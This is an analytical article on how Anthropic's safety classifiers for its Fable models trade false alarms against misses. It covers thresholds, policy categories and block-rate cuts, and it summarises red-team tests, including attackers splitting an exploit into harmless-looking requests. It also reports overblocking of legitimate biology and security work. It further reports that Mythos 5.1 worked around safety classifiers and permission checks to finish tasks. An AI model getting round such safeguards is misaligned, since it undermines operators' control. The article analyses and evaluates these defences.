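Suppose a plainly harmful request scores 0.90 and a reworded version scores 0.60. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 blocks the first and passes the second, while a threshold of 0.50 blocks both. The lower threshold adds a margin that narrows the paraphrase gap, but the operator has to accept more false alarms, because the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.50 and 0.70.

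An attacker who can lower the score to 0.40 still gets through, so the margin works best against rewordings that change the score only a little. It can't make up for a classifier that scores a disguised request far too low.

An operator can also widen the margin through the rules used for training, by putting more harmless content on the blocked side. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to distinguish:

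| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, incident response, questions about past vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from accidental blocks in the margin |

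By these definitions, much of the work that Lee described was benign, and the filter should have let it through. A security company may run break-in tests legally every day, but Anthropic blocked them on purpose because a request often doesn't reveal whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Better recognition of meaning would reduce the blocks on benign work but not those on break-in tests.

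The categories also affect how Anthropic counts failures. The company considers a jailbreak minor if it reaches only content in the margin, because that content is unlikely to be harmful. This is reasonable if the line between low and high risk is in the right place, but it also lets the company call a successful bypass of its filter minor, so outsiders need enough detail to check the classification. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for this purpose, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

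### Narrower rules from August to November

On August 7, Anthropic announced that new biology rules had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had consulted experts, written detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier on data generated from the new rules. The model could now help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and give more support to health professionals. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

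*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes two months of complaints before the change, including reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. The overblocking had also become a running joke, and one observer remarked that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the changes to the safeguards as a response to customers. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a software vendor, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, would have about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Interventions can include correct blocks as well as false positives, so the figure is not a measure of false positives alone,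 though it is often described that way.

Part of the reduction came from a change of policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which people write programs. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, which contain only machine instructions. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the type of code is a clue to who is asking. It is an imperfect clue because anyone can download open-source code.

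Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 would also intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. This was probably the August reduction described again rather than a second cut, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new model.

A further reduction followed in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these were the only two kinds of block, the overall figure implies that roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were about cybersecurity.

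Together, the August and November cuts would leave biology blocks at about 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% of their level at launch. The two cuts in cybersecurity blocks would leave them at 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of their level before Fable 5.1. Both estimates are rough because the company measured different products at different times. The cybersecurity baseline may also include the extra false alarms that the retrained classifier caused in July, in which case part of the improvement only reversed that increase.

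### Why shares of sessions and exchanges differ

The launch figure of under 5% can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's experimental system flagged in early 2026, because the first counts sessions and the second counts exchanges. A session can contain many exchanges, and a single fallback is enough for the whole session to count toward the 5%.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions, or 5%, include a fallback, and each session has 20 exchanges. If each of those 50 sessions has only one fallback, the filter has flagged 50 of 20,000 exchanges, or 0.25%. If every exchange in those sessions triggers a fallback, it has flagged 1,000, or 5%. With 100 exchanges per session, the range is 0.05% to 5%. The published figure is therefore compatible with any flag rate from that of the earlier system to a hundred times as high.

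The filters also covered different subjects. The experimental system screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters also covered cybersecurity, distillation and most ordinary biology, so a higher flag rate on Fable 5 would not mean that its classifiers were less accurate at the same task.

The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK mistook the 5% for a false-positive rate. It includes sessions in which the filter correctly blocked something harmful, and it is a share of all sessions rather than of harmless texts. The false-positive rate could be lower or higher, depending on how the flags are spread.

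The average also doesn't show which users are blocked. If 2% of all sessions were about biology and every one of them led to a fallback, the model would be almost useless for a biologist's work, but the overall fallback rate could still be below 5%.

### What false alarms cost and what reduces the cost

The immediate effect of a false alarm on Fable 5 is that the user gets an older model's answer instead. For a simple question the difference may be negligible, since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are also capable models. It is much larger for tasks that only Fable 5 can do, and those tasks are the reason to use it. An interruption partway through a long programming job can also waste the work already done.

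False alarms do the most harm to people whose work resembles the threat. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led an effort there to build an AI scientist, complained about restrictions on AI work aimed at cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Security teams have a similar problem, because they have to wait for a filter to improve while attackers can use other models.

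False alarms can also affect how AI agents behave. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with other unauthorised shortcuts, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic does not report how many involved a mistaken block, but an agent that learns to work around blocks would be a problem for any operator.

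Anthropic argues in its defence that the realistic alternative to an overcautious filter was no general release. Until a better biology classifier was ready, people who wanted help with programming, finance or writing would have used Opus for everything, instead of only for flagged requests. The company also told users in advance that the filters were too strict. These points justify a broad filter as a temporary measure, especially where a miss could help someone kill many people, but they become weaker the longer the filter stays in place.

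A fallback reduces the harm from each false alarm and limits what an attacker can gain. In Anthropic's capability tests, the cybersecurity classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. An attacker would gain something only by getting past the classifiers.

Verified access addresses the problem that a researcher and an attacker can send the same text. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme in which accepted organisations work with reduced safeguards on systems they are authorised to protect. A second programme covers the life sciences. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes, and organisations can apply through them for access to Mythos.

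Verification also has limits. Students and independent researchers may find it harder than a large company to prove that their work is legitimate, and someone could steal or misuse an approved account. Verification also takes time to set up. During the June shutdown, for example, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, is a partial alternative. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the programme because it lets them use Mythos's abilities only for this defensive task, not for arbitrary requests.

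Narrower rules help people who never apply for verification, such as a patient asking about a blood test. But the rules have to describe harmless work in enough detail for a classifier to recognise it, and attackers can imitate the work that each exception describes. The August update therefore left dual-use research blocked and relied on verification for the scientists who do it.

### OpenAI's topic stage

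OpenAI's cascade on GPT-5.6 starts with a broad rule that does not interrupt users. This first stage only detects a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a second model assesses the danger. Fable 5's original biology filter, by contrast, triggered a fallback based on the topic alone.

Like Fable 5's original filter, the topic stage should handle paraphrase fairly well. Code words and encodings are a greater risk because they can hide a request's topic as well as its aim, and the second model never receives what the first stage misses.

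High recall in the topic stage alone would be weak evidence that the whole system is safe. The second stage has the harder task of distinguishing a vaccine project from a weapons project on the same topic, so a test of it must include harmless biology questions.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard now has a similar structure. An activation probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to a second stage, which decides what to block. The companies' designs therefore differ less than a comparison with Fable 5 at launch suggests. The number of users who notice the filter depends mainly on how much dual-use work the final stage blocks.

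### Whether fewer false alarms meant more misses

An operator can reduce blocks in several ways, with different effects on recall. Raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier can't improve recall. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses. Changing the rules to allow more content lowers the number of blocks without any change in accuracy. Anthropic changed the rules and retrained its classifiers, so we can't tell from the fall in blocks alone how recall changed.

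For the August biology update, the company says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it does not describe the test or give recall figures from before or after the update. Fallbacks could plausibly have fallen by 85% without a serious loss of recall, because nearly all the questions blocked at launch must have been harmless. But recall could also have dropped without a visible effect on that figure. If only one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, letting all the harmful ones through would hardly change the number of fallbacks.

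Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on the company's set of harmful examples. This is reassuring about known kinds of request, but a test they already pass completely can't show whether a later version is better or worse. Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers blocked real requests to find vulnerabilities. It sampled these from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, which excluded any disguised requests the probes failed to flag.

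Tests with live or automated attackers are more informative. Anthropic and three outside organisations tested Fable 5.1:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated attacker with up to 400 calls per task | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
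| Gray Swan | Automated attacker with 24 vulnerable code files | Flaws identified, but no working exploit |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two questions, both dual-use |

The first row is the best evidence on whether loosening the filter increased misses, because Anthropic ran the same test on both versions. The attacker in the test received feedback when a request was blocked and could return to an earlier point and try again. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model, which is enough to detect a large change but perhaps not a small one.

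In ten sessions, testers at Trajectory Labs split an attack into requests that were individually defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. Still, the sessions show that individually harmless requests can contribute to an attack, a weakness that a better reading of each request might not fix.

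The results at launch are only a loose baseline. SC Media reports that a private bounty programme with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. But Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw after five days of work, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test of Fable 5. The later tests used different tasks and amounts of effort, so counting successes can't show whether the filters became stronger.

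Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, despite a 55% fall in blocks. The published cybersecurity tests make a large increase in misses under Fable 5.1 unlikely, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or testers it hired. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep traffic from these models for 30 days, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests, including some that the filters missed at the time. Publishing how many it finds would give outsiders a better idea of how much looser filters let through. These figures are most needed for biology, where Anthropic cut fallbacks the most and published the least about recall.
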